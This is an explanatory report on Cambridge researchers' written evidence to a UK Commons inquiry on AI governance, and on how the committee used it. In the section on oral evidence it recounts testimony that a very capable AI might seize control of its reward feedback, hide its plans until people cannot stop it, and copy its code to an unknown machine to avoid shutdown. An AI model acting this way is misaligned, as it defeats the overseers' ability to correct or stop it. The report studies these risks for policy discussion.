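# The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's evidence to the Commons inquiry on the governance of AI

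## What was the inquiry, and who sent this evidence?

In October 2022 a committee of British MPs opened an inquiry into the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) and asked the public for written evidence. Five researchers submitted a joint response, four from the University of Cambridge and one from the Universitat Politècnica de València in Spain. Their document, referred to here as the Cambridge evidence, has the reference number GAI0094. Three of the five held posts at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which studies the risks of human extinction and the collapse of civilisation, and how to reduce them. The committee published the document and quoted it in an interim report in August 2023.

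### What a select committee can do

A select committee is a cross-party group, of either backbench MPs or Lords, that Parliament assigns to examine a subject. Each government department has a Commons committee of up to 11 members that monitors its spending, policies and administration, according to UK Parliament's *Select Committees*. The Science and Technology Committee, chaired by Greg Clark, ran the AI inquiry. The committee became the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in 2023.

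Such a committee cannot make law or force a government to change course. It may "send for persons, papers and records", but it cannot use that power to compel ministers to attend, and it has no accepted way of punishing people who ignore it. *Select committees*, a guide by the think tank the Institute for Government, attributes most of a committee's influence to good will and the fear of looking bad. Governments have promised to reply to every committee report within 60 days, though they often take longer. In this inquiry, the reply to the interim report came 77 days after the report was published, according to the dates in UK Parliament's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*.

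A committee takes written and oral evidence. Anyone may send written evidence in reply to an open call, and the committee can publish and cite it. Oral evidence is what witnesses say when MPs question them, normally in public and with a published transcript. The committee chooses these witnesses, who often send written evidence as well. Its reports cite oral evidence by question number and written evidence by reference number, so a footnote reading "Q45" refers to a witness's answer and one reading "GAI0094" refers to the Cambridge evidence.

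### The policy under examination

When the call for evidence went out, Britain had no law written specifically to regulate AI, and the government did not want one yet. On 18 July 2022, in the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI*, ministers had proposed leaving AI to existing regulators, each within its own field. Under this sectoral approach, the medicines regulator handles AI in medical devices and the financial regulator handles AI in banking.

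The department reasoned that the danger of an AI system depends mostly on what people use it for, so the regulator who knows the use should judge the danger. It thought a fixed central list of risks would soon go out of date. It also gave regulators two characteristics for recognising AI instead of a definition. The first was adaptiveness, meaning that the system has learned its behaviour from data, which can make its reasoning hard to explain. The second was autonomy, meaning that the system acts without a person's continuing control, which can make responsibility hard to assign.

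The scheme would be based on six principles. Regulators were to ensure that AI is safe, technically secure and working as designed, suitably transparent, and fair. A legal person must be responsible for it, and people must be able to contest its results. The principles would have no statutory force at first, and the department wanted regulators to try guidance and voluntary measures before stricter ones.

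The paper acknowledged weaknesses in existing regulation. Regulators' remits overlapped, some risks might have no regulator, and regulators' powers were unequal. For example, the Information Commissioner's Office could fine an organisation under data protection law, but the Equality and Human Rights Commission could not issue fines under equality law.

One of the department's own examples shows where its plan would be hard to apply. A start-up has built a customer-service platform on a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text, and hopes to expand into legal, financial and perhaps medical advice. Under the plan, it would look to the regulators of those fields, who would issue guidance jointly or at least coordinate it. The example leaves out the company that trained the underlying model. The principles could in theory apply to that company, because the department meant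 them for anyone in the AI life cycle whose activities create risk, but no regulator was specifically responsible for such companies.

Researchers call an underlying model of this kind a foundation model. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Foundation models in the public sector* (2023) describes it as AI built to produce a wide variety of outputs, with OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4 as examples. The Cambridge authors used the phrase "large, costly, wide-capability foundation models or general purpose AI systems", and stressed that developers tailor these models to particular tasks. Because the models are so costly, few companies make them and many others build on them.

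In the July 2022 paper, the department also said it wanted regulators to concentrate on "real, identifiable, unacceptable levels of risk" and leave low or hypothetical risks alone. This is reasonable for a regulator with a small budget, but anyone who studies catastrophes was bound to notice that regulators following the rule would have trouble spotting unprecedented disasters, because these count as hypothetical.

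Ministers had promised a fuller white paper, a formal statement of policy, by the end of 2022. The new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published it on 29 March 2023 as *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023). It kept the earlier design but merged the safety and security principles, leaving five for existing regulators to apply. There would be no new AI regulator and, at first, no new legislation. Ministers expected to add a legal duty on regulators to have "due regard" to the principles later, unless monitoring showed that the scheme worked without one. The larger change was to add central functions within government, including monitoring AI risks across the economy and scanning for new ones. The white paper mentioned existential risks from artificial general intelligence, AI that would match people across most kinds of thinking, and rated them "high impact but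 low probability".

### The course of the inquiry

The committee launched its inquiry on 20 October 2022, according to UKAuthority's *Impact of AI on the public sector select committee inquiry launched*. The law firm Lewis Silkin reproduced the questions in *House of Commons Select Committee seeks evidence on AI regulation* (2022). The MPs asked how effective current governance was and what would make AI more transparent and explainable to the public. They asked how public and private bodies should scrutinise decisions involving AI, and whether people had adequate means of challenging its use. They also asked who should regulate AI and how, whether the legal framework was fit for purpose, whether the country needed more legislation or better guidance, and what it could learn from abroad.

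The committee had announced an inquiry roughly into biased algorithms and opaque decisions, and its questions suited that subject. None of them mentioned foundation models or catastrophe, so researchers with other concerns had to raise them under the headings on regulation and law.

Submissions were due on 25 November 2022, four months before the white paper, so respondents who kept to the deadline could comment only on the July 2022 proposal. BCS (2022), the professional body for computing, said it drew its evidence from its earlier response to that proposal.

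Hearings began on 25 January 2023. The transcript in the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) shows that nine MPs put 96 questions to four witnesses that day. Michael Osborne and Michael Cohen, machine learning researchers at Oxford, appeared first, followed by witnesses from a trade body and a medical AI firm. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published its interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023), as HC 1769 on 31 August 2023. By then, the committee had published over 100 written submissions and heard 24 people. In the report, it accepted the sectoral approach as a sensible start and pressed for a narrow AI bill.

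Three more hearings followed that autumn and winter, with nine more witnesses, bringing the total to 33. Most of the nine were regulators, including the heads of Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office. Matt Clifford, the Prime Minister's representative at the AI Safety Summit, also appeared, as did Michelle Donelan, the secretary of state whose department had written the white paper.

The committee did not call any author of the Cambridge evidence as a witness. The only Cambridge academic it called was Mihaela van der Schaar, who spoke about AI in medicine. Osborne and Cohen, both from Oxford, were the ones who discussed existential risk with the MPs in person. The committee therefore had the Cambridge authors' argument only in writing, and no MP questioned them about it in public. Any use the committee made of it can be traced only through the text and footnotes of its reports.

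The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published its final report, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (HC 38), on 28 May 2024. It had agreed the report five days earlier, with a general election coming. Commons committees cease to exist when Parliament dissolves, and any draft they have not agreed by then stays unpublished unless a new committee takes it up.

### The authors and their centre

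The list of written evidence in the interim report gives each author's post:

- Haydn Belfield, academic project manager at CSER and at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a second Cambridge centre that works on AI
- Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, acting director and principal researcher, also at both centres
- Shahar Avin, senior research associate at CSER
- José Hernández-Orallo, professor at the Universitat Politècnica de València
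- Giulio Corsi, research associate at the Leverhulme Centre

The committee lists these five people as the senders and names no organisation, although it does name one for dozens of other submissions, such as those from Microsoft and the Nutrition Society. The evidence is CSER's only in that most of the five worked there and one was running the centre. Two had no CSER post on the list, and the evidence is not a statement of the centre's position.

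CSER sometimes submits evidence in its own name. Avin, Sundaram and colleagues wrote *Written evidence (RSK0063)* "on behalf of" the centre for a House of Lords committee on risk planning. Their co-author Jess Whittlestone had moved to a think tank, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, by the time of the AI inquiry. From there, she and Richard Moulange, a Cambridge doctoral student, sent the Commons committee a separate document on extreme risks from AI (GAI0071). The two AI submissions are easy to confuse because one has a former CSER author and both have Cambridge affiliations.

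The Lords risk evidence is also the best source for what CSER researchers mean by an extreme risk. Avin and colleagues use the term to cover both global catastrophic risks and existential risks. A global catastrophic risk could bring severe loss of life or value across the whole world. They report that the field has not settled on a threshold. Some works set it at ten million deaths, and others at a tenth of the human population, which is about eighty times as many at today's population. An existential risk would mean human extinction, or permanent and drastic damage to what humanity could become. Humanity could recover from a global catastrophe but, by definition, not from an existential one.

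They also proposed analysing such risks by asking which critical system a threat would break, how the damage would spread around the world, and why people would fail to stop it. In a pandemic, a disease attacks the body, travels through transport networks and human contact, and spreads faster than people can contain it. On this view, the danger a hazard poses depends on how vulnerable society is to it. That evidence treated AI as one of several hazards, alongside biotechnology, climate change and nuclear weapons. Its recommendations relevant to AI included funding regulation, auditing and academic research, so that outsiders could hold the developers of new technologies to account, and having Britain lead on arms control for military AI.

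The group had advised Parliament on AI five years before the Commons inquiry. *Written Evidence to Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (Beard, 2017) drew on contributions from Ó hÉigeartaigh, Avin and Belfield, three of the five people who later wrote the Commons evidence. The first part covered the benefits of AI and who would receive them, and the second covered the possibility that future advances would pose catastrophic risk. The third discussed regulation, and there Beard acknowledged that government intervention could make the problem worse as well as better.

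### Before or after ChatGPT?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within months it had changed what most MPs thought AI was. The date of the Cambridge centre's evidence matters because a warning about foundation models is more impressive if it was written before that release.

UK Parliament's inquiry page gives the deadline as 11:59pm on 25 November, five days before the release. The list in the interim report has no dates, and the reference number is a poor guide to when evidence was sent. The IET's *Governance of artificial intelligence inquiry* (2022), from the engineers' professional body, is GAI0021 and dates from 24 November, and BCS sent GAI0022 the next day. But Carnegie UK (2022) headed its submission, GAI0041, "December 2022", and BILETA (2022), an association of technology lawyers, gives 13 December as the publication date of GAI0082. These bodies may have sent their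 evidence late, or they may have dated their own copies by the day they released them. Either way, a number as high as 94 doesn't prove that the evidence was sent in November.

The Centre most likely met the deadline and wrote its evidence before ChatGPT was released. One small clue is that it gave GPT-3 and Google's PaLM as examples of foundation models. Those were natural choices in the autumn of 2022, but a few months later ChatGPT would have been hard to leave out. This conclusion is based on the committee's timetable and the two model names, not on a dated copy.

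## What did the evidence argue and recommend?

Searches did not turn up a full copy of the Cambridge evidence. The only sure guide to its content is two passages quoted in the interim report of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. One describes how companies build products on foundation models, and the other suggests that Britain could "act as a bridge between different systems" of regulation. The authors' answers to the committee's questions, and any list of recommendations, remain unknown. Some of them had written about the same problems in 2021, in submissions to the European Commission and the Cabinet Office. Those submissions are evidence of what they thought a year earlier, but do not establish what they told the MPs.

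### The passage on foundation models

The first passage concerns foundation models that companies have "tailored to (or 'finetuned' for) particular tasks and application areas". A developer first trains a model on an enormous collection of text, which is the expensive stage. The developer or another firm then fine-tunes the model by training it further on a much smaller set of examples from one field, such as legal letters, so that it performs better in that field. The fine-tuned model keeps much of what it learned in the first stage, including its faults.

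Neither quoted passage mentions extreme risk or uses the term "frontier AI", which UK policy took up only in 2023. That term covers the most capable models of the day, so a model can lose the label when a rival overtakes it. The description in the evidence can still apply to a model that has been overtaken. GPT-3, one of its two examples, was more than two years old in autumn 2022 and no longer the most capable model, but many companies were still building on it. A rule that covered only frontier AI could miss a model like that.

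The Whittlestone and Moulange evidence, GAI0071, was about extreme risk. The recommendations that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) summarised in *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI) inquiry* come from GAI0071, not from the Cambridge evidence.

### Why these models trouble a sectoral approach

A sectoral approach works well when one firm builds one product for one purpose. The medicines regulator can examine a scanner that uses AI, question the company that made it and order a correction. But the company that trained a foundation model may not work in any regulated field, while the products built on the model are used in several.

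Suppose, to take an example that is not in the evidence, that three firms adapt the same language model. One uses it to sort job applications, another to rank patients' messages by urgency, and the third to give tenants legal advice. During its original training, the model learned to treat ungrammatical English as a sign that the writer is unreliable. As a result, the first product marks down good applicants, the second gives a message about chest pain a low priority, and the third tells tenants with strong claims that they have weak ones.

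Suppose three firms build products on the same AI model, and a fault in the model affects all three. The equality regulator sees a hiring tool that may discriminate, the medicines regulator sees a triage product that misjudges some patients, and a legal regulator sees bad advice. Each regulator has a plausible local explanation, such as poor fine-tuning data, and tells the firm in its own field to fix the product. The firms can add checks or fine-tune again, but they cannot retrain the underlying model and may have no right to inspect it. Because nobody compares the three cases, nobody asks the developer about them, and a fourth firm that builds on the model the next month gets the same fault.

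Regulators could solve part of this by sharing information. The competition, data protection and communications regulators set up a forum to do so in 2020, and the financial regulator joined the next year (Roberts, Babuta and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom*). None of the three regulators in the example was a founding member. The data protection regulator might have noticed something, since all three products handle personal data, but only if the fault looked like a data protection problem. The central monitoring that the white paper proposed would also help someone spot the pattern, but it would not give anyone the power to make the developer correct the model.

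A further difficulty is that models have such a wide range of abilities that nobody can list all their uses in advance. The Brussels think tank Bruegel notes that foundation models can show capabilities their developers did not foresee. Patrick Vallance, the government's former chief scientific adviser, told MPs that even people very close to the field had been surprised by what the models could do. A regulator may therefore not learn that a model is being used in its field until a product is already on sale.

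A single AI law does not remove the problem. The European Union's draft AI Act put each application into a risk category according to its intended use. Bruegel traces this design to product liability law, which assumes that a product has one well-defined purpose. The British and European plans were very different, but under both, regulators had to know what a system was for before they could decide how to treat it.

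### What three of the authors told the European Commission

Three of the five Cambridge authors, Belfield, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh, had raised this problem with the European Commission in August 2021. They were among the six signatories of Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues (2021), *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission's Proposal for a Regulation*. The group supported the draft Act, particularly its focus on risk, but thought it would soon become outdated.

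Their example was a firm that fine-tunes a general language model to help make decisions in law or healthcare. The draft set mandatory requirements for such high-risk systems, but it was unclear whether the firm or the original developer had to meet them. Clarke and colleagues warned that this could create loopholes. They urged the Commission to work out how to identify and regulate "high-risk uses of general purpose systems" before those systems dominated the market. They did not say which company should have to meet the requirements.

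The group also objected to the limits on what the Commission could add to its high-risk list. A new entry had to fall within one of eight areas and threaten people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Clarke and colleagues pointed out that a digital assistant giving financial, legal or medical advice did not seem to fit any of the eight. Such an assistant might also promote certain products or ideologies to millions of people, shifting markets or democratic politics while doing little measurable harm to any one user. The group therefore wanted the Commission to be able to add systems from any area, and systems that threatened society as a whole. ChatGPT appeared fifteen months later, and millions of people were soon asking it for such advice.

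Several of their other proposals dealt with how authorities learn of problems. Under the draft, users would report problems to the provider, which would then report to the authorities. Clarke and colleagues wanted users, unions, competitors and whistle-blowers to have more direct ways to report to the authorities. They also proposed a European database of AI incidents. In the invented example above, such a database might let an investigator find the three complaints together, as long as each report named the underlying model.

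They were also wary of letting industry write the technical standards. A company whose AI health adviser was less accurate for one group of patients might lobby for a measure of fairness that hid the difference, or alter the test data until the difference disappeared. They recommended that civil society and the proposed European Artificial Intelligence Board help set the standards. They wanted the Commission to review its lists on a fixed timetable, because arms control regimes had often failed to keep theirs up to date.

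These proposals are a better guide to the thinking of some of the five than of others, because Avin and Corsi did not sign the submission. Whittlestone did, so it is as much background to GAI0071 as to the Cambridge evidence.

### The case for regulating uses

A witness to a later House of Lords inquiry into large language models illustrated the government's argument that risk depends on context. Using a model to write poetry, the witness said in a transcript published by UK Parliament, carries different risks from using it to recommend medical treatment. A regulator responsible for the model itself would have to either burden people writing poetry with rules strict enough for medicine or leave patients unprotected. The witness added that much existing law already applied to these models, even though nobody had written it with AI in mind.

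Some of the industry evidence to the inquiry fits this view. Hugh Milward of Microsoft UK told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee in February 2023 that AI was not a new technology. If that is right, regulators have been dealing with it for years and need not start again.

Roberts and colleagues add that the British method is flexible. When police forces in England and Wales began to use live facial recognition, the College of Policing could issue national guidance without waiting for Parliament to pass a law. The EU, by contrast, had to revise its draft Act to deal with large language models, and would have found that much harder once the Act was law. But they acknowledge that under the British method, guidance protects people only as well as the legislation behind it.

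*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) later raised a more technical objection. It argued that systems built for a defined task give lawmakers a coherent basis for rules on matters such as discrimination, due process and privacy. General-purpose systems have no shared purpose, and their many applications have mostly technical features in common, such as model size and computing power, neither of which corresponds to a particular harm. Rules aimed at these systems therefore tend to be broad but shallow.

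### How well the Cambridge position stands up

The argument from context is right about many harms, but it does not deal with the invented example. A fault will do more damage in medicine than in poetry, but it may be the same fault in both, and it is easiest to correct in the model they share. The Centre's description allows for this because it distinguishes making the model from adapting it. A government could regulate adaptation by sector and still place some duties on the company that made the model.

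The objection about flexibility is weaker. The College of Policing could act quickly because it knew who was using facial recognition and had the authority to guide them. No British regulator had comparable knowledge of and authority over the developers of foundation models.

The objection about technical properties is harder to answer, and the two quoted passages don't answer it. "Large" and "costly" are the sort of properties that *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* finds unhelpful, and the quoted description gives no threshold for either. In 2021, Clarke and colleagues offered a partial answer, suggesting that the EU's public database of high-risk systems might record a model's size and the computing resources used for it. Such figures can be useful in a register even if they are a poor measure of danger, because a register doesn't have to impose duties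 on everyone above a certain number. However, it would not require anyone to repair a faulty model.

By March 2023, the government had accepted part of the criticism. In its white paper, quoted by Roberts and colleagues, it admitted that it was not yet clear how to divide responsibility among the companies in an AI supply chain. In *Written evidence submitted to DSIT*, CLTR welcomed the white paper's recognition that foundation models might need different regulation from applications in a single sector. Roberts and colleagues thought the risk of poor governance was especially high for general-purpose systems, but wanted to keep the sectoral approach and give its regulators more power, capacity and coordination. That position is consistent with everything in the Cambridge authors' quoted description of foundation models.

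### Extreme risks in the authors' earlier work

Two of the five, Belfield and Ó hÉigeartaigh, had already challenged the government's treatment of extreme risks. In September 2021, they and six others wrote *Reconfiguring Resilience for Existential Risk* (Maas, Cooke and colleagues, 2021), CSER's response to the Cabinet Office's plans for a national resilience strategy. The Cabinet Office had suggested that some existential risks were so unlikely that it might "not be practicable for Government to plan for them".

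Maas and colleagues replied that governments already plan for some very unlikely disasters. The chance of a large asteroid strike in the next century is perhaps one in a million, yet the American and European space agencies have programmes to defend against one. They also argued that small annual risks add up. They cited models in which the yearly probability of nuclear war might be as high as 1.17%. At that rate, a child born today would have a nearly 60% chance of seeing a nuclear war within a 77-year lifetime.

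The nuclear calculation is correct if the annual risk stays the same, but its starting figure is at the high end of uncertain estimates. The document lists unaligned artificial general intelligence, meaning one whose goals conflict with human interests, as an existential risk, but gives no yearly probability for it. The calculation therefore shows why a government should not dismiss a small risk, but it doesn't show how large the AI risk is.

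Maas and colleagues recommended that the government invest in ways for AI developers to prove their claims about safety, especially for systems used in critical national infrastructure. These included audits by outsiders, exercises in which a team tries to make a system fail, rewards for people who find faults, and subsidised computing for academics. They also wanted the government to track AI research and measure what deployed systems could do and what harm they caused. They thought occasional meetings of experts were too slow and piecemeal for this, and that better measurement would let ministers act earlier, sometimes with a lighter touch than regulation.

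The Cambridge authors could have used this earlier work to answer the July 2022 policy paper's advice on hypothetical risks. The two quoted passages don't show whether they did.

### Britain as a bridge

The second quoted passage is about where Britain stands in relation to other countries' AI rules, which were diverging by the spring of 2023. According to Roberts and colleagues, the EU, Canada and Brazil had introduced cross-sector AI regulations, while China had separate rules for applications such as recommender systems and generative AI. A company selling the same model in all these places could face several sets of requirements.

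It is not clear from the quoted words what acting as a bridge would involve. Britain might develop tests that regulators elsewhere would accept, or help governments with different laws agree on common standards. It had no AI law of its own to defend, which could make this easier. Maas and colleagues had also supported an active foreign policy in earlier work, arguing that no country could make itself resilient to global risks alone.

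This would work only if other governments wanted the help. In 2021, Clarke and colleagues expected the EU's AI Act to help set standards around the world. Roberts and colleagues thought Britain's success would depend heavily on decisions made elsewhere, particularly in the EU, and warned that the country could become a "reluctant follower". If companies design their models for the larger European market, they may have little use for a British compromise.

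The description of foundation models gives Britain a practical reason to try anyway. Both of its examples, GPT-3 and PaLM, came from American companies. If a British regulator traced a fault to either model, the people able to correct it would be abroad.

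## Where do the committee's reports echo it?

The committee cited the Cambridge evidence twice in its interim report and never in its final one. Neither citation concerns extreme risk. On that subject the committee relied on the Whittlestone and Moulange evidence (GAI0071), two Oxford witnesses and the press. Some of its conclusions resemble the Cambridge authors' views but don't cite them, and others go against what researchers worried about extreme risk had told it.

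### The two citations

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee first cites the evidence in paragraph 7 of its interim report, while explaining how AI development had changed. It quotes the Centre's description of foundation models to help show that AI has become a general-purpose technology. The committee doesn't use the quotation to support a recommendation.

The committee blurred the description in its next sentence, writing that people often use "foundation models", "generative AI" and "large language models" interchangeably and defining them all as AI that can "use tech in the place of a human being". Michael Osborne had used those words at the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's first hearing, but only about generative AI. His phrase doesn't distinguish the company that trains a model from those that adapt it.

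The committee discussed who is responsible for what under the heading of liability, but it used sources other than the Centre's evidence there. Jennifer Cobbe and Jatinder Singh, from a different Cambridge research group, described AI supply chains that run through cloud services, outside data sources and content delivery networks. The Trades Union Congress said that with so many parties shaping a system, it was hard to identify who was responsible for discrimination. DeepMind proposed dividing responsibility according to which part of the chain was most likely to lead to harm and which company could practically comply. Under that test, the developer of a foundation model would often be responsible for faults in it. The Centre's evidence supports the same conclusion, but the committee had sources that dealt with liability more directly.

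The second citation, in paragraph 118 of the interim report, concerns Britain's role abroad. The Cambridge authors wanted the country to influence the global discussion of AI regulation "in a way which is more compatible with the UK's approach". They wrote that this would deliver high standards and protections and let Britain act as a bridge between different systems. In this passage, at least, they were advising the government on how to promote its own approach rather than asking it to adopt another country's.

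The committee introduced the quotation by saying Britain could play "a convening role". It then recommended inviting as wide a range of countries as possible to the coming AI safety summit, which fits the idea of a bridge. But it also wanted a separate forum where "like-minded countries" with liberal, democratic values could protect one another against the enemies of those values. Nothing in the quoted passage suggests such a forum. Hugh Milward of Microsoft had come closer to suggesting one when he told the MPs that "the West" had to stay ahead in AI.

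### What a footnote can prove

The interim report's footnotes cite only about a quarter of the 103 entries in its list of written evidence, so the two citations show that someone, probably on the committee's staff, had read the Cambridge document and found it useful. They don't show that it changed anyone's mind. The committee could have found a description of foundation models in many places. Its comments on Britain's international role responded to Rishi Sunak's decision to hold the summit, which he had announced in June 2023, more than six months after the deadline for evidence.

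A proposal would be better evidence of influence if it appeared in the Cambridge document and later in the committee's recommendations, but not in the government's plans or other submissions. Neither quoted passage contains such a proposal.

The lack of a footnote is also weak evidence that the committee ignored a submission. Osborne and his colleague Michael Cohen sent the committee two written submissions, and the interim report cites neither, but MPs had clearly read at least one of them before the January hearing. Greg Clark, the chair, asked Cohen about the economic benefits it described, and Aaron Bell later said they had reached "the slightly bleaker part of your written evidence". An MP could have used the Cambridge evidence in the same way to prepare for a hearing.

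Appearing in person made a much larger difference to how often the committee cited someone. Eleven footnotes in the interim report refer to Osborne's spoken answers.

### Extreme risk and the other submission

The interim report sets out twelve challenges for AI governance, beginning with bias and ending with the "Existential challenge". The committee summarised the last by saying that some people think AI is a major threat to human life, and added that "if that is a possibility, governance needs to provide protections for national security". The committee therefore treated human extinction as a matter for the security services, and it did so again in its final report.

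The committee's written source for this part of the report was the Whittlestone and Moulange evidence, not the Cambridge evidence. It described ways that AI could threaten national or international security. People might use AI to develop new biological or chemical weapons. AI might also escalate a conflict unintentionally or undermine nuclear deterrence. Deterrence depends on each side believing that the other could strike back, so weakening that belief could make a first strike more tempting. None of these scenarios requires an AI system to turn against its makers.

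Whittlestone and Moulange also made three recommendations, which CLTR summarised. They wanted Britain to support its regulators with a wider network of experts who could find and address gaps in regulation. They thought extreme risks might need rules that apply across sectors and anticipate danger, especially as AI becomes more capable. They also wanted Britain to work with other countries on shared risks. The committee used their scenarios but did not mention their recommendations, though some of its own were similar.

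The rest of the committee's material on the danger came mostly from outside the inquiry. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the government's Foundation Model Taskforce, had written in the *Financial Times* about "God-like AI" that might escape human control. Matt Clifford, a government adviser, had said that the models he expected within two years could pose threats that "could kill many humans". Lord Sedwill, a former National Security Adviser, however, told a Lords committee that he did not expect AI to change military doctrine as much as nuclear weapons had.

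### What Osborne and Cohen told the MPs

Cohen explained to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee how AI might cause human extinction. He compared training an AI system with training a dog. A dog that gets treats for good behaviour learns to behave well, but if it finds the treat cupboard, it can help itself. A bear would probably take the treats by force. Developers train some AI systems by giving them positive feedback, and a system much smarter than people might seize control of the feedback. Cohen said it would then put as much energy as possible into keeping control, leaving none for humans.

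He thought this applied only to agents that make long-term plans using a learned model of the world. Systems that only make predictions or imitate people did not worry him in the same way. He therefore thought "AI" was "the wrong concept" for a law and wanted governments to prohibit certain algorithms. Regulators could examine the design of these algorithms without having to decipher the models the algorithms produced.

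Cohen's approach to deciding what to regulate differed from both the government's and the Cambridge authors'. The government started with what people use a system for, while the Cambridge authors' quoted description starts with a model's size, cost and range of abilities. Under Cohen's approach, a very large model that only predicted text might escape the strictest rules, while a smaller planning agent might not. That distinction has since become harder to draw, because developers now train language models further so that they can act as agents.

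Osborne was closer to the government on method, telling the MPs that they needed to consider AI case by case, according to its application. But he endorsed Cohen's warnings and called the bleak scenario realistic, saying that AI might pose as much risk to humans as humans had posed to the dodo. He also feared an arms race, both between the United States and China and among technology companies. He said that Google had publicly declared itself willing to accept more risk in releasing AI tools because of competition from OpenAI.

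Some MPs were doubtful. Stephen Metcalfe asked why people could not just pull the plug. Cohen replied that a system much smarter than people would avoid raising suspicion while they could still stop it, and might copy its code to a machine nobody knew about. Metcalfe called this "an unrealistic scenario" and changed the subject. Bell compared the fear of AI to the fear that the particle accelerator at CERN, the European physics laboratory, would destroy the universe. Cohen said academics had looked closely at both and dismissed only the fear about CERN. He answered the comparison but made academics sound more united than they were.

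The committee used little of this testimony in its discussion of existential risk. It repeated Cohen's image of a button on Mars labelled "geopolitical dominance" that would kill everyone if pressed. He had argued that no country would race to reach the button if every country understood what it did. The committee also repeated Osborne's suggestion that international controls on nuclear weapons could be a model for AI. It left out the proposal to prohibit certain algorithms and the treat cupboard example, so readers of the interim report learn that some experts fear extinction but not how they think it would happen.

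### The sceptics and the committee's own view

The interim report also quotes two sceptics, both from *MIT Technology Review* newsletters. Joelle Pineau, vice-president of AI research at Meta, said that a focus on artificial general intelligence "takes the oxygen out of the room" for other discussions. Will Douglas Heaven, an editor at the magazine, suggested that "if something sounds like bad science fiction, maybe it is". Neither of them answers Cohen's argument. Pineau is talking about where people should direct their attention, and she could be right even if the danger is real. Heaven gives a reason to be suspicious, but many real inventions once sounded like fiction.

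The committee did not choose between the two sides in that passage, but it had shown its leaning in paragraph 16, where it wrote that people should not view AI as something that "creates sentient machines capable of self-improvement and independent decisions". It saw AI as like other technologies, in that humans instruct a tool and use its output.

This treats several separate claims as one. Cohen's argument does not rely on sentience, the capacity to have feelings or experiences, because a system could pursue positive feedback without feeling anything. The claim about independent decisions is also hard to reconcile with the government's July 2022 paper, which treated autonomy as one of the two characteristics of AI. Osborne had endorsed that approach in his answer to the committee's first question.

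The committee did not repeat the statement in its final report, which UK Parliament published in May 2024. That report describes plans by the AI Safety Institute, the government body that grew out of Hogarth's taskforce, to test autonomous systems for their ability to "autonomously replicate, deceive humans and create more powerful AI models".

### What the interim report recommended

In its interim report, the committee mainly asked for a "tightly-focussed AI Bill" in the parliamentary session that would begin in November 2023. It argued largely that if ministers missed that session, a general election would probably delay any law until late 2025, nearly three years after the white paper, and that the European Union's AI Act might by then have become the standard everyone followed.

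It suggested only one provision for the bill, a duty on regulators to have due regard to the white paper's principles. The government already expected to introduce that duty. The duty would have applied to existing regulators but would not have made anyone responsible for regulating the developer of a foundation model, so the problem described in the Centre's evidence would have remained.

The committee also asked for a gap analysis, a review of whether regulators had the resources and legal powers to apply the principles. Whittlestone and Moulange had also wanted someone to identify regulatory gaps, but so had the government, which promised "horizon scanning and gap analysis" in its white paper. The committee added the question of whether any regulator needed new powers.

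The committee also thought the government might need "a more well-developed central coordinating function". Others had called for better coordination, including the trade body techUK, which suggested expanding the existing forum of digital regulators. The monitoring that Belfield and Ó hÉigeartaigh urged on the Cabinet Office in 2021 would also suit a central body. But the passages the committee quoted from the Cambridge evidence don't mention a central body, a bill or a gap analysis, so we can only guess whether the full document agrees with these recommendations.

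The committee considered calls to pause the development of some kinds of AI and was "unconvinced that such a pause is deliverable". It urged the government to speed up its work on governance instead. It said policymakers could not responsibly ignore AI leaders who asked for regulation, but warned that companies with an advantage sometimes use regulation to defend it against newcomers. The quoted Cambridge passages don't mention a pause. Osborne had come closer to supporting one when he told the MPs to "play for as much time as we can".

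### The final report

The AI safety summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. At the committee's hearing on 8 November, MPs questioned Clifford and Emran Mian, a senior official. According to the final report, Clifford listed the summit's achievements, including a declaration signed by 28 countries and the European Union, and an agreement by leading developers to work with governments on testing models before release. China signed the declaration, so the summit brought together countries with very different systems of regulation, as a bridge would have to do. The committee commended the government for the summit.

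However, the committee did not want the summits to lead to a global regime for governing AI. It was "unconvinced that such a prospect is either realistic or desirable". It expected countries to keep different rules, for geopolitical reasons or because of healthy economic competition. This is compatible with the Cambridge evidence's idea of a bridge, which assumes that the systems on either side are different. The committee's view is harder to reconcile with the testimony of Osborne and Cohen, who had both hoped for international regulation of the most dangerous AI.

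In its final report, the committee concluded that existential risk "should not be ignored", but that policy should focus mainly on "the here and now". It thought the government's rating of the risk as "high impact but low probability" appeared accurate. Yet it had just quoted an international scientific report, prepared for a summit in Seoul, which found "no consensus among experts" on how likely the worst outcomes were. Disagreement among experts doesn't support a low estimate any more than a high one, and the committee gave no other evidence for the low one.

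The committee wanted regulators to concentrate on present harms and the national security apparatus to take main responsibility for existential risk, with support from the AI Safety Institute. It thought governments should discuss the risk at international meetings if it became more acute. This is the committee's clearest disagreement with Whittlestone and Moulange, who wanted ministers to consider anticipatory regulation across sectors. Security agencies can assess a danger, but they don't regulate the companies that build AI models. Metcalfe, who had dismissed Cohen's scenario, chaired the meeting at which five MPs agreed the report.

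The committee also advised regulators to accept that nobody can fully explain some models, and to focus on testing their outputs. This is sensible for problems such as bias, which show up in a model's answers. But Cohen had told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that for a catastrophic danger, running tests "is not going to help much". He said a sufficiently capable system would hide its plans until people could no longer stop it.

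The committee asked for less on legislation than it had in 2023. The government had declined to bring in a bill before the election, and in its final report the committee asked only that the next government "stand ready" to legislate if existing laws and voluntary commitments prove insufficient. It wanted ministers to state the criteria that would trigger a decision to legislate, such as a model's performance or the computing power used to train it, and to report to Parliament every quarter on whether the criteria had been met.

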